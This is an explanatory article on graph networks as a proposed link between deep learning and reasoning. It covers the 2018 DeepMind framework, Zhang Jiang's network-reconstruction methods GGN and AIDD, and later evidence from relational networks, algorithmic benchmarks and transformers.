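# Zhang Jiang on graph networks as a link between deep learning and reasoning

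## What is a graph network, and why was it expected to help deep learning reason?

Zhang Jiang is a professor of systems science at Beijing Normal University and one of the founders of Swarma Club, a Chinese community for research on complex systems and artificial intelligence. Zhang has long been interested in networks. *周日公开活动* ("Sunday public event"), which Zhang posted as jake (2013), advertised a talk by Zhang on networks as the skeleton of complex systems. From about 2018 to 2020, Zhang promoted graph networks, a design for neural networks that compute on things and the relations between them. The design came from a June 2018 paper led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who hoped it would help deep learning reason.

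A graph is a set of nodes (things) joined by edges (relations between them). Atoms and their bonds form a graph, and so do towns and the roads between them. A graph neural network is any neural network that computes on a graph by passing information along its edges, and researchers had built such networks for more than a decade before 2018. "Graph network" is a narrower term for the general form that the DeepMind group defined to bring the existing varieties under one description.

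### The problem as it looked in 2018

By 2018 deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had made rapid progress in image recognition, translation and game play. Its practitioners generally tried to build in as little as possible and let training do the rest, an approach known as end-to-end learning. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) give the prominent example of translation, where systems that turned one sequence of words into another worked very well without explicitly parsing the sentence. They considered it rational to use more data in return for more flexible learning, because data and computing power were cheap.

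Deep learning systems struggled in conditions that differed from their training. Critics, including Gary Marcus, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, had pointed to weaknesses in understanding complex language and scenes, reasoning about structured data, and learning from little experience. Battaglia and colleagues thought these tasks all required what they called combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new situations by recombining known parts and relations. For example, a person who knows how to take a plane, get to San Diego and order in an Indian restaurant can plan an evening that combines all three without having had one like it. A comparable test for a neural network would be to train it on scenes with three or four colliding balls and then give it a scene with seven.

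"Reasoning" has a broad, technical meaning in this argument. Battaglia and colleagues define relational reasoning as manipulating representations of entities and relations, using rules for combining them. An entity is something with attributes, such as a stone with a mass. "Heavier than" is a relation between two entities. Some relations depend on the setting. For example, whether a stone falls faster than a feather depends on whether there is air. A rule takes entities and relations as input and outputs others. By this definition, a network that predicts where balls will roll is reasoning, even though it produces no proof or explanation. Success at such predictions therefore doesn't show whether the same design would help with logical argument or planning.

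### Inductive bias

A learner needs assumptions as well as examples, because the same examples can support many different conclusions. Infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, for instance, and someone who fits a straight line has assumed that the underlying process is simple. An inductive bias is an assumption of this kind built into a learning system, so that it favours some solutions over others before it sees data. A good inductive bias reduces the number of examples the system needs, while a bad one rules out the right answer or makes it hard to find.

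Convolutional networks, long the standard tool for images, show how much a well-chosen bias can reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and an output of the same size, a fully connected layer, in which every input pixel can affect every output pixel, has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the image, and a filter of three by three pixels has nine weights. This relies on the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, both of which are roughly true of photographs.

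Recurrent networks rely on a similar assumption about time. They apply the same function at each step of a sequence, to the current input and a summary of what came before. This suits processes whose laws do not change over time.

Both designs contain a relational inductive bias, an assumption about which things interact and how. In the convolutional case, neighbouring pixels interact; in the recurrent case, each step interacts with the one before it. The fully connected layer has almost no such bias, since everything can interact with everything. Battaglia and colleagues admit that they have no precise formal definition of the term, but the examples make the idea clear enough. In 2018, deep learning had standard components for grids and sequences but not for arbitrary patterns of relations.

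Their example is a network that must compute the centre of mass of a solar system's eight planets from a list of their positions and masses. The order of the list does not affect the answer, but a plain fully connected network does not have that fact built into its structure. Eight planets can be listed in 40,320 orders, and in the worst case the network has to learn each one separately. Processing every planet with the same function and then adding up or averaging the results avoids this problem, because sums and averages do not depend on order.

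Predicting where each planet will move takes more, since the planets pull on one another. If xᵢ stands for the state of planet i, its next state can have the form

x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where g works out the pull of planet j on planet i, the symbol Σ adds up the pulls, and f moves the planet accordingly. The same g serves for every pair. Now add moons. The pull between two moons of different planets is tiny, and a modeller may decide to leave it out, so that the sum runs only over the bodies that matter to body i. A list of which bodies matter to which is a graph.

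### The argument for graph networks

The 2018 paper has 27 authors, most of them at DeepMind and the others at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Edinburgh. They describe it as part position paper, part review and part unification. The position is a claim about where AI research should go, the review gathers other people's results, and the unification expresses existing approaches in a common mathematical form, which is valid whether or not the position is right. On Google's research site, Battaglia and colleagues give a more modest abstract, offering only a rough taxonomy of existing approaches and a common framework for expressing them.

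The position comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People deal with new situations largely by recombining familiar things, relations and skills, and AI with human-like abilities would have to do so too.
2. Deep learning was poor at this, and its avoidance of explicit structure was probably part of the reason.
3. A system recombines parts more easily if it represents the parts separately and applies the same learned rules to all of them.
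4. Graphs can represent any pattern of relations between pairs of things, and neural networks can learn rules that operate on graphs.

The conclusion is that researchers should make combinatorial generalisation a top priority and build relational inductive biases into deep learning, and that graph networks are one good way to do so.

The claim about what was holding deep learning back needs the most support. It would be wrong if larger general-purpose networks, given more data, learned to recombine familiar parts without anyone building the parts in. Battaglia and colleagues argue only briefly against that possibility, citing the critics and remarking that an approach that avoids explicit structure could be expected to struggle with problems that require it. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, and later experiments could test it.

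Battaglia and colleagues did not want to return to the older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. When data and computers were expensive, methods such as logic, grammars and probabilistic graphical models were valuable because they built in strong assumptions. Deep learning went to the other extreme and assumed very little. Battaglia and colleagues call the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning a false one, and compare it to asking whether an animal is a product of nature or of nurture. In a graph network, the designer decides that there are nodes and edges, with one rule for all edges and another for all nodes, and the network learns those rules through training.

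### One block, step by step

The basic unit is the graph network block, which takes a graph as input and returns a graph with updated values. The input has three parts: a value v for each node, a value e for each edge, and a global value u for the whole graph. Every edge points from a sender node to a receiver node. Battaglia and colleagues use the example of rubber balls connected by springs. The balls are nodes, with position, velocity and mass. The springs are edges, each with its stiffness, and gravity is the global value. The block updates the edge values first, then the node values, then the global value.

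1. **Update each edge.** e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u). The function φᵉ takes the old value of edge k, the values of its receiver r and sender s, and the global value. For a spring, the result might be the force between its two balls.
2. **Sum the edges arriving at each node.** ē′ᵢ = Σ e′ₖ, over all edges k that end at node i. This might be the total spring force on ball i.
3. **Update each node.** v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ē′ᵢ, vᵢ, u). The total force, the ball's old state and gravity together give its new position and velocity.
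4. **Pool the edges and the nodes.** ē′ = Σ e′ₖ over all edges, and v̄′ = Σ v′ᵢ over all nodes. The pooled nodes might give the total kinetic energy of the system.
5. **Update the global value.** u′ = φᵘ(ē′, v̄′, u). This might be the net force and total energy.

The three functions φᵉ, φᵛ and φᵘ are usually small neural networks, and they contain everything the block learns. An average, a maximum or another operation can replace the sums, as long as it ignores the order of its inputs and accepts any number of them.

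An example without learning shows the arithmetic. Three nodes are linked in a chain, A–B–C, and have the values 1, 2 and 4. Each link is a pair of edges, one in each direction. The edge rule sets each message to the sender's value minus the receiver's. The node rule adds half the sum of a node's incoming messages to its value.

| Node | Old value | Messages arriving | Half their sum | New value |
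|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | from B: 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | from A: 1 − 2 = −1; from C: 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | from B: 2 − 4 = −2 | −1 | 3 |

The four messages add up to 0, and the new node values add up to 7. If the global value is the sum of the node values, it stays at 7, because the block has only moved quantity between neighbours.

In this first pass, node C had no effect on A, which would still have come out at 1.5 if C had held 10 instead of 4. Running the block again on its own output carries C's influence through B to A, which then reaches 2 in the original case and 3.5 if C starts at 10. After m passes, information can reach a node from at most m edges away, unless the global value provides a shortcut. Researchers therefore stack or repeat blocks, which breaks a long computation into a series of small local ones.

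If we attach a fourth node, D, holding 6, to the end of the chain next to C, the same two rules give 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. They still contain only one adjustable number, the one half. A fully connected layer with three inputs and three outputs has nine weights and can't take a fourth input, so four nodes need a new layer with sixteen weights, which has to be trained. Battaglia and colleagues describe this ability to apply the same rules to a larger graph as a form of combinatorial generalisation that graph networks support automatically. Sharing the rules also provides more training examples from the same data, because the edge function learns from every edge in every training graph. For instance, a single scene of four balls, all joined by springs, gives it twelve examples.

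However, a rule that runs on a new graph may not give sensible answers there. If we attach D to B instead of to C, B has three neighbours. Its value then jumps from 2 to 4.5, returns to 2 on the next pass, and keeps alternating between the two. On either chain, by contrast, repeated passes make the values settle at the average of the nodes. A rule that works on chains can therefore fail at a hub like B, and a trained network can fail in the same way if its training graphs had no hubs. The architecture guarantees that the rule can be applied to a new graph, but experiments are needed to test whether the rule is right for it.

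The 2018 paper shows that many existing designs are graph network blocks with some pieces left out or simplified. The design that became by far the most important is self-attention, the mechanism at the core of the transformer networks behind modern language models. It updates each word in a text with a weighted sum of information from other words, and it computes each weight from the pair of words. In the paper's terms, this is a graph network in which every word has an edge to every other. But a graph with all possible edges doesn't show which words belong together, so the network has to learn that from data. Transformers can therefore count as graph networks while having little of the built-in structure recommended in the paper.

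### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Battaglia and colleagues call graph networks "only one step forward" and list several of their weaknesses. For example, recursion (a procedure that calls itself), control flow and repeating a step until some condition holds are easy to express in a computer program but need extra assumptions in a graph. This matters for the hope of better reasoning because much reasoning involves trying something, checking it and going back.

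Message passing also cannot distinguish certain graphs. For example, six identical nodes can form either one ring or two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours exactly like itself, so every node receives the same messages and ends up with the same value, however many passes the network makes. The totals across all six nodes are also the same. Unless someone first gives the nodes distinguishing marks, this kind of network cannot determine whether all six are connected, which is easy to see in a drawing.

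Another difficulty is that objects and their relations can change during the computation. When an object breaks, its node should split into several, and an edge for physical contact should exist only while two objects touch. The basic block updates the values on a graph but does not add or remove nodes or edges. In 2018, researchers were still working on methods for doing this.

The largest gap is how to obtain the graph. For a molecule or a road network, the data already list the parts and the connections. But a photograph is only a grid of pixels, and recordings of a crowd show how each person moved without showing who was reacting to whom. Connecting every node to every other node avoids the choice, but the number of edges then grows with the square of the number of nodes, from 9,900 directed edges for 100 nodes to 999,000 for 1,000. It also gives up the assumption about who interacts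 with whom, which was the point of using a graph. Battaglia and colleagues report that no single method could yet reliably pick out discrete entities from sensory data, and they leave inferring sparse connections as an important direction for future work. Beijing Normal University lists inferring hidden connections from records of behaviour among Zhang's research interests.

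## What did Zhang Jiang say and build with graph networks from 2018 to 2020?

Zhang gave a talk, "Deep Learning on Complex Networks", in Chengdu on Friday 23 November. The notice from jake has no year, but it must be 2018, because the abstract mentions graph attention networks, which date from 2017, and the previous Friday 23 November was in 2012. In the abstract, Zhang noted deep learning's progress with images, speech, language and games, and asked whether the same techniques could work on complex networks. The talk would cover classifying nodes, predicting links, classifying whole graphs, and predicting how node states change over time.

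Zhang asked what deep learning could do for the study of networks. This is almost the reverse of the question in the 2018 graph networks paper, where Battaglia and colleagues asked how graphs could help deep learning.

Zhang's group soon had results on some of these tasks. In December 2018 it posted a method for the fourth, predicting dynamics. The group's news page also lists a preprint on link prediction with graph attention networks in October 2019 and a paper on classifying networks in January 2020. Under 1 October 2019, it lists a special session on graph networks and machine learning that the group hosted with Swarma Club at CCCN2019, a conference on complex networks.

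On 27 October 2019, Zhang spoke at a one-day workshop on complex systems and social computing in Beijing. The programme on Huodongxing, an events website, lists Zhang's half-hour talk as "From simple rules to machine learning: the evolution of methods for modelling complex systems". In the abstract, published by Swarma Club (集智俱乐部, 2019), Zhang describes most complex systems as networks of interactions. Modellers traditionally wrote simple rules for how individuals interact and checked whether the rules reproduced the behaviour of the whole. Zhang says this gives insight into underlying mechanisms but is hard to combine with detailed data about the individuals. The group's alternative was a program that automatically builds a model from records of a system's behaviour, learning both the system's dynamics and its interaction network. Zhang planned to end by comparing the two approaches.

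Neither abstract mentions reasoning or relational inductive bias, and no talk, article or transcript has been found where Zhang argues that graph networks would help deep learning reason. The closest lead is Zhang's article "From graph networks to causal inference: five steps in the automatic modelling of complex systems" (title translated), listed in a reading-group notice from 集智俱乐部 (2023). The title suggests an interest in causes, which also appears in the group's technical papers.

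### Finding a network that nobody can see

The program that Zhang Jiang described in Beijing was the Gumbel Graph Network (GGN). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first described it in *A General Deep Learning Framework for Network Reconstruction and Dynamics Learning* (2018) and published the final version in a journal under the same title (2019). Zhang Jiang conceived and designed the study. The first author, Zhang Zhang, was one of six people who ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

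Suppose we can watch ten weights moving on a table but can't see the springs between them. Working out which weights are directly connected is called network reconstruction. Correlations are an unreliable guide, since two weights may move together only because both are attached to a third. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about brains and climate systems, where strongly correlated regions often have no direct connection.

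GGN instead looks for the network that makes the system's behaviour easiest to predict. The chain A–B–C from the previous section shows why this can work. Its nodes started at 1, 2 and 4 and moved to 1.5, 2.5 and 3, because each node added half the sum of its differences from its neighbours. Now suppose we have only those six numbers and must guess the links. With the factor of one half, three of the possible guesses give these predictions:

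| Guessed links | Predicted A, B, C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 0 |
| A–B only | 1.5, 1.5, 4 | 2 |
| All three pairs | 3, 2.5, 1.5 | 4.5 |

We don't know the factor either, but of the eight ways to link three nodes, only the true chain fits all three moves with a single factor. If all three pairs were linked, for example, A's move would require a factor of one eighth and B's would require one half. Ruling out wrong links this way depends on using the same rule for every link. If each link could have its own rule, a false link could carry a message of zero and have no effect on the moves.

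Trying every possible network soon becomes impossible as the number of nodes grows. Ten nodes have 45 pairs, which can be linked in about 35 trillion ways. GGN therefore has to improve its guess gradually, using two parts.

The first part, the network generator, stores an adjustable probability that each possible edge exists and uses these probabilities to draw a candidate network. The second part, the dynamics learner, is a graph neural network that takes the candidate network and the current state of every node and predicts the following states. It uses the edge and node steps of a graph network block, without the global value, but it computes a message for every pair of nodes and sets the message to zero where the candidate network has no edge.

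Zhang and colleagues then use the difference between the predictions and what happened to train both parts, alternating between them. With springs, for example, they adjust the dynamics learner for 50 rounds while the generator stays fixed, then the generator for 5. They explain that networks usually change more slowly than the states of their nodes, and that a small change to the network can alter the dynamics dramatically.

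### Making yes-or-no edges trainable

Neural networks learn by small adjustments. The training program works out how the error would change if it nudged each number slightly, and moves the number in the direction that reduces the error. But an edge is either there or not, so it can't be nudged. GGN gets round this with an existing technique called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. In a simplified but equivalent form of the paper's equation, the value of an edge is

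A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + n) / τ))

Here s is the edge's score, which training adjusts. It equals log(α / (1 − α)), where α is the probability that the edge exists. The noise n is the difference between two random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, drawn anew for each sample. The temperature τ controls how close the result comes to a plain yes or no.

An edge with a score of 1 has a probability of 0.73. If the noise is −0.4, the sum is 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the edge's value is then 0.65, a partial connection. At a temperature of 0.1, dividing the sum by the temperature gives 6, and the value is 0.998, so the edge is almost fully present. With noise of −1.4, the sum is −0.4 and the value at the lower temperature is 0.02, so the edge is almost absent. Over many draws, the sum is positive 73% of the time, so at low temperatures the edge appears in about 73% of draws, matching its probability.

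All the randomness comes from n, so the program can still calculate how a small change in s would affect the edge and hence the prediction error. At low temperatures, though, this effect can be too small to help much with training, because the edge is already close to yes or no. In the example with noise of −0.4, raising the score from 1 to 1.1 increases the edge's value by about 0.02 at a temperature of 1 but by less than 0.002 at a temperature of 0.1.

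### How well GGN worked

All the tests used simulated systems, so the true network was known. In a first demonstration, springs connected a fifth of the pairs among ten weights, and GGN classified 97.8% of possible links correctly. Classifying every pair as unlinked would have scored about 80%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried GGN on three other systems. In a Boolean network, often used to model gene regulation, every node is 0 or 1, and a fixed table of rules determines its next value from those of its neighbours. In a coupled map lattice, each node has a continuous value. This value follows a simple formula that can produce chaos, and it also mixes with the neighbours' values. The Kuramoto model describes oscillators that pull each other towards or away from a common rhythm. Zhang and colleagues trained GGN on 5,000 short records of each system.

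The main competitor was Neural Relational Inference (NRI), a 2018 method that also learns a network and its dynamics together. NRI trains a separate neural network to infer links from the recorded behaviour, while GGN stores a number for each link. The table gives results for the less regular version of each system, where behaviour is chaotic or unsynchronised. A dash means that NRI could not handle the case.

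| System | Nodes | Links classified correctly, GGN | Real links found, GGN | Links classified correctly, NRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean network | 10 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 48.1% |
| Boolean network | 30 | 90.0% | 60.1% | 46.0% |
| Boolean network | 100 | 95.7% | 25.0% | – |
| Coupled map lattice | 10 | 99.3% | 100% | 54.7% |
| Coupled map lattice | 30 | 99.9% | 100% | – |
| Kuramoto model | 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 51.7% |
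| Kuramoto model | 30 | 81.0% | 70.0% | – |

GGN was excellent on the small systems and on both sizes of coupled map lattice. NRI did little better than chance, but the comparison was not entirely fair. On the Kuramoto model, for instance, Zhang and colleagues gave NRI two measurements per oscillator instead of the four its designers had used, and they acknowledge that this lowered its score.

With 100 Boolean nodes, GGN missed three quarters of the real links. It still scored just under 96%, because each node had four inputs and so only 4% of the possible links were real. A method that found no links at all would have scored 96%.

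In the non-chaotic version with 100 nodes, each node had two inputs. By the paper's error rates, GGN found about 100 of the 200 real links and added about 1,500 false ones. Yet its dynamics learner predicted 98.2% of the nodes' next states correctly, so good predictions do not guarantee that GGN has found the right network. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a Boolean rule can ignore one of its inputs, and a link that has no effect cannot be detected from the data.

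GGN could also identify links accurately but predict states poorly. On ten non-chaotic Boolean nodes, it classified 99.1% of links correctly but predicted only 69.4% of next states. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent network with no graph, predicted 84.1%, and it predicted better than GGN in four of the six Boolean tests. But on the coupled map lattices, GGN's prediction errors were hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the LSTM's.

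Training was also unreliable. On the coupled map lattices and the Kuramoto model, about one run in five performed worse than usual, and with too little data GGN tended either to succeed or to fail outright. With the group's computing power, GGN could handle at most 100 nodes. It also assumed that the network never changes and that the next state depends only on the present one, so it could not model systems with longer memory.

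### AIDD, the follow-up

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) presented an improved method, AIDD (automated interactions and dynamics discovery), in *A Universal Framework for Reconstructing Complex Networks and Node Dynamics*. *Physical Review E* accepted the paper in June 2022, according to Swarma's *Code Summary*, a list of the group's papers and programs.

The most important change was to reconstruct the network one node at a time. Predicting a node's behaviour requires only the nodes that affect it, so AIDD never has to process all the possible edges at once and could handle 2,000 nodes. AIDD also adds a small penalty for every edge in the candidate network, which discourages false edges that don't improve predictions. It maximises the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, so the same training objective works for continuous, discrete and yes-or-no states.

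Zhang and colleagues score AIDD's networks by the chance that the method ranks a real link above a non-link, known as the AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 however few links there are, so this measure avoids the problem with the 100-node Boolean result. On 2,000 weights connected by springs, AIDD scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the type of network. With half of the nodes in a 100-node network unobserved, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy above 95% for the links among the observed nodes.

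The test closest to real data used a known network of 100 yeast genes, although a simulator generated the gene activity. AIDD scored 0.82 on this test, better than three standard statistical methods.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the learned model was good enough to use for controlling the system. They trained AIDD on ten weights with 18 springs, and trained a second neural network, the controller, to make all ten weights move in the same direction by pushing only three of them. The controller trained entirely on AIDD's learned model. It also worked when they transferred it to the original simulation, and after about six steps the errors in the two were nearly identical. In a second test, the controller had to synchronise oscillators, and it failed in the same way on the learned model and the original simulation.

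Zhang and colleagues argue that control is a harder test than prediction, because a model can predict well from correlations alone but must get causes right to show what an intervention will do. The control test is good evidence for small simulated systems. AIDD still needs a lot of data from varied starting conditions, which they admit is often hard to obtain.

### Where the graph comes from, and whether this is reasoning

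Battaglia and colleagues left open how to obtain a graph when the data do not include one, and these methods offer a partial solution. Zhang and colleagues describe a known network as an inductive bias that makes large systems easier to predict, and observe that most graph neural networks need someone to supply the network. GGN and AIDD instead learn the links during training. The designer assumes only that some fixed network exists and, in most tests, that the same rule applies throughout it.

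However, someone still has to identify the nodes. Both methods start with a separate record for each weight, gene or oscillator, so they don't help pick out the objects in a photograph.

The links that GGN learns also apply to only one system. Its table of edge probabilities for one set of springs would be useless for another set, and GGN would need new recordings to learn a new table. The rule for how a spring pulls could carry over, but the 2019 experiments did not test this, because they used new starting states on the same network as in training. They therefore provide little evidence about combinatorial generalisation, which would require the rule to work on networks not used in training.

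The dynamics learner reasons in the broad sense used by Battaglia and colleagues, since it applies a rule to things and their relations. Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. For example, if gene A can affect only gene B, and B can affect only C, then A can reach C only through B. GGN and AIDD estimate which links exist and predict numbers, but they do not draw such conclusions. A person or another program could reason about the recovered network, but the conclusions would be only as reliable as the links, and in GGN's worst test about fifteen out of every sixteen links were false.

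## Does building in relations make neural networks reason and generalise?

The 2018 argument for graph networks includes the claim that relational structure helps neural networks reason and generalise. Experiments support this on many small, well-defined tasks. The argument also includes a stronger claim, that neural networks need this structure and that general-purpose networks would keep failing without it. This stronger claim has become much harder to defend as general-purpose models have improved.

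### Questions about pictures

A year before the graph networks paper, a DeepMind team that included Battaglia tested a simpler design called the Relation Network. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built it to answer questions that depend on comparing things. It computes

answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q))

where oᵢ and oⱼ are two objects and q is the question. The function g compares the two objects, the sum runs over all pairs, and f turns the total into an answer. Both functions are small neural networks. As in a graph network block, the same g serves every pair, but there is only one pass, and nobody tells the network which pairs matter.

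The main test was CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids with questions about them, such as whether any rubber things are the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. A convolutional network reduced each image to a coarse grid, and Santoro and colleagues treated every cell as an object, even if it contained half a cube or bare background. An LSTM encoded the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

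| Who or what answered | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 |
| Guessing from the type of question | 41.8 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Convolutional network and LSTM | 52.3 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| The same, with attention to parts of the image | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 |
| The attention model, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
| Convolutional network, LSTM and Relation Network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 |

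On questions that compare attributes, the best earlier model was barely better than guessing, and the Relation Network did slightly better than people. But better tuning and training alone raised the attention model's score on these questions from 52.3% to 75.4%, about half of the improvement, so the relational design can account for only the other half.

DeepMind's *A neural approach to relational reasoning* (2017) presented the design as a way for networks to generalise to new combinations of objects. The CLEVR score is weak evidence for that, because the same program generated the training and test images. The score does show that the network could learn to compare objects, which the other networks had done poorly.

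### Gluing blocks together

The cognitive scientist Kelsey Allen used a more demanding test to show what graph networks could do in physical reasoning in her MIT talk *Principles and Applications of Relational Inductive Biases in Deep Learning* (2019). Hamrick, Allen and colleagues (2018) describe the full experiment in *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines*.

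The player sees an unstable tower of two to ten blocks and can glue pairs of touching blocks before gravity switches on. The player loses a point for each pair glued and gains one for each block that stays in place. Keeping the whole tower up with as little glue as possible earns ten more points. In one example with six blocks, doing nothing earns 1 point, gluing one pair earns 2, and gluing the two correct pairs earns 14.

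In a task that involved gluing together pairs of blocks in towers, 25 people averaged 900 points out of a possible 1,977 on 135 towers. Hamrick and colleagues then trained several networks by trial and error, including a plain fully connected network and a graph network with an edge between every pair of blocks. Both could try to glue any pair, and neither had built-in knowledge of physics. The graph network averaged 884 points more than the fully connected network, and the human average fell between the two. However, the networks had trained on 100,000 towers of each size, while the people had an hour.

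Part of the 884-point gap may come from how Hamrick and colleagues trained the networks. A plain network has a fixed number of inputs, so they trained nine, one for each size of tower. The graph network learned from all the sizes, starting with the smallest. Being able to learn from every size is an advantage of the design. When the researchers trained one plain network on all the sizes, filling the unused inputs with zeros, it averaged only 78 points.

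### When a network's structure matches the procedure

In principle, a large enough plain network can represent anything that a graph neural network can. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore compared how many examples each kind of network needs to learn a task. They explain the difference by algorithmic alignment, meaning that a network learns a task easily if its parts correspond to the steps of a procedure that solves the task and each step is easy to learn. They measure alignment by multiplying the number of parts by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest step. A lower result means better alignment.

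Finding the shortest route between towns is a good example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate d of each town's distance from the start and repeatedly applies the rule

d′(u) = minᵥ [d(v) + cost(v, u)]

The new distance to town u is the smallest total, over all towns v, of the current distance to v plus the length of the road from v to u. Suppose the road from A to B is 3 km, the road from B to C is 4 km, and the direct road from A to C is 10 km. Using only direct roads from A, the distances are 3 km to B and 10 km to C. Applying the rule once more reduces the distance to C to 7 km, because 3 + 4 is less than 10.

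A graph neural network already has this structure. Its edge function has to learn an addition, and its node function has to learn to pick the smallest result. Its repeated passes carry out the loop over towns and rounds, which a plain network has to learn in full.

Xu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that better alignment lowers an upper bound on the number of examples needed. The most artificial assumption is that each part of the network trains separately and is given the correct intermediate answers. For the task of summing the squared differences between all pairs of objects, the bound for a plain network exceeds the bound for a graph neural network by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects.

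Their experiments used ordinary training, without intermediate answers, and largely matched the theory:

- **Difference between the most and least valuable treasure in a set.** A plain network was right 9% of the time. A network that processes each treasure separately and adds up the results scored 96%.
- **Colours of the two treasures that are furthest apart.** The network that processes treasures separately scored only 21%, since distance depends on two treasures at once. Graph neural networks scored over 90%.
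- **Cheapest route in a game with unknown costs.** Graph neural networks needed at least four passes to do well, and scored 94% with four.
- **Whether some of a set of numbers add up to zero.** Graph neural networks failed. A network designed to check every subset scored 98%, but that approach soon becomes impractical, because 20 numbers have more than a million subsets.

The plain network's accuracy on the treasure task rose from 9% to 100% when Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value beforehand, so that the network only had to subtract the first value from the last. Good data preparation can therefore substitute for choosing the right architecture.

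The graph neural networks in these experiments connected every object to every other, so the graphs did not indicate which relations mattered. The networks' advantage therefore came from computing on pairs of objects and repeating the computation.

### Larger problems than those in training

The theory assumes that test problems resemble the training problems, but combinatorial generalisation also requires solving problems that differ from them. The usual test of this for algorithms is CLRS-30, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). It covers 30 classic algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting and finding shortest paths. Networks train on small examples, often with the algorithm's intermediate steps as hints, and are then tested on larger ones.

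Recent results are strong. *FloydNet* (2026) describes a network that works out how two things are related from how each relates to a third. It scored above 95% on most of the algorithms with no hints during the test, though it needs a separately trained model for each algorithm. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's method solved several of the problems without error. Their network has separate operations for discrete states and for numbers, much like the original algorithms, and it trains with the correct state supplied at each step, so its designers built in far more than a graph.

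High scores can also hide wrong solutions. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that earlier methods got most nodes right on Bellman–Ford but often got the whole graph wrong. If a network gets each of 64 nodes right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole graph only 53% of the time. At 95% per node, it solves the whole graph 4% of the time.

One reason networks fail on larger graphs is that nodes there may have more neighbours. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a result by Yehudai and colleagues that a graph neural network can fit small graphs perfectly with a rule that fails on large ones. The averaging rule that worked on chains but failed at a hub had the same weakness. Larger graphs can also produce numbers outside the training range, such as longer distances.

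How well a network handles larger graphs depends on the task. In *GraphBench* (2025), a newer set of tests, performance held up fairly well on larger graphs and improved on two tasks, but errors rose sharply on a third, calculating flows through a network. No architecture was best on every task. Relational structure therefore makes generalising to larger problems possible, and often helps, but a designer still has to find a version that suits the task.

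### Transformers as graph neural networks

Self-attention makes a transformer a graph network in which every word has an edge to every other. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, writes out the equations. Leaving out some details, a transformer updates word i as follows:

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V hⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that represents word j, and V is a learned transformation that turns hⱼ into a message. The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant word j is to word i, and the network computes it from the two words. The second formula converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

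In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might have a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "slept" and for itself. If only these three words are counted, the weights are about 0.79 for "cat" and 0.11 for each of the others. The new representation of "it" will consist mostly of information about the cat. In another sentence, the same learned rule could link "it" strongly to a different word.

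Graph attention networks, which Zhang included in the 2018 Chengdu talk, use the same formula but add up messages only from a node's neighbours in a given graph. If every node is a neighbour of every other, the result is the attention step of a transformer. *X-LogSMask* (2026) contains a formal proof of this for the standard transformer encoder layer. Most language models differ slightly, because each word receives messages only from itself and earlier words.

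The transformer, the most successful design in deep learning, supports part of the argument Battaglia and colleagues made in 2018. It has considerable built-in structure, much as they recommended. It keeps a separate representation for each word and applies the same learned rules to every pair of words. It also handles inputs of different lengths.

But a transformer learns its relations instead of starting with them. Joshi sees this as an advantage when nobody knows the right graph beforehand. In a folded protein, for example, parts that are far apart along the chain can interact, and a graph that links only neighbours would leave out these interactions.

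Hardware also helped transformers win. A transformer connects every token to every other, so most of its computation is large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. Graph neural networks that pass messages along a sparse graph have to look up each node's neighbours, which Joshi says makes them orders of magnitude slower to train at typical sizes. *Everything is Connected* (2023) likewise calls transformers the graph neural networks that are "winning the hardware lottery". Their dominance is therefore poor evidence that supplied relations are useless, because researchers have not been able to compare the two approaches at the same scale on hardware that suits both.

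### What general-purpose models can do

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about graphs. Suppose every node of a graph needs a colour, and every edge has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell graphs where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from graphs where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

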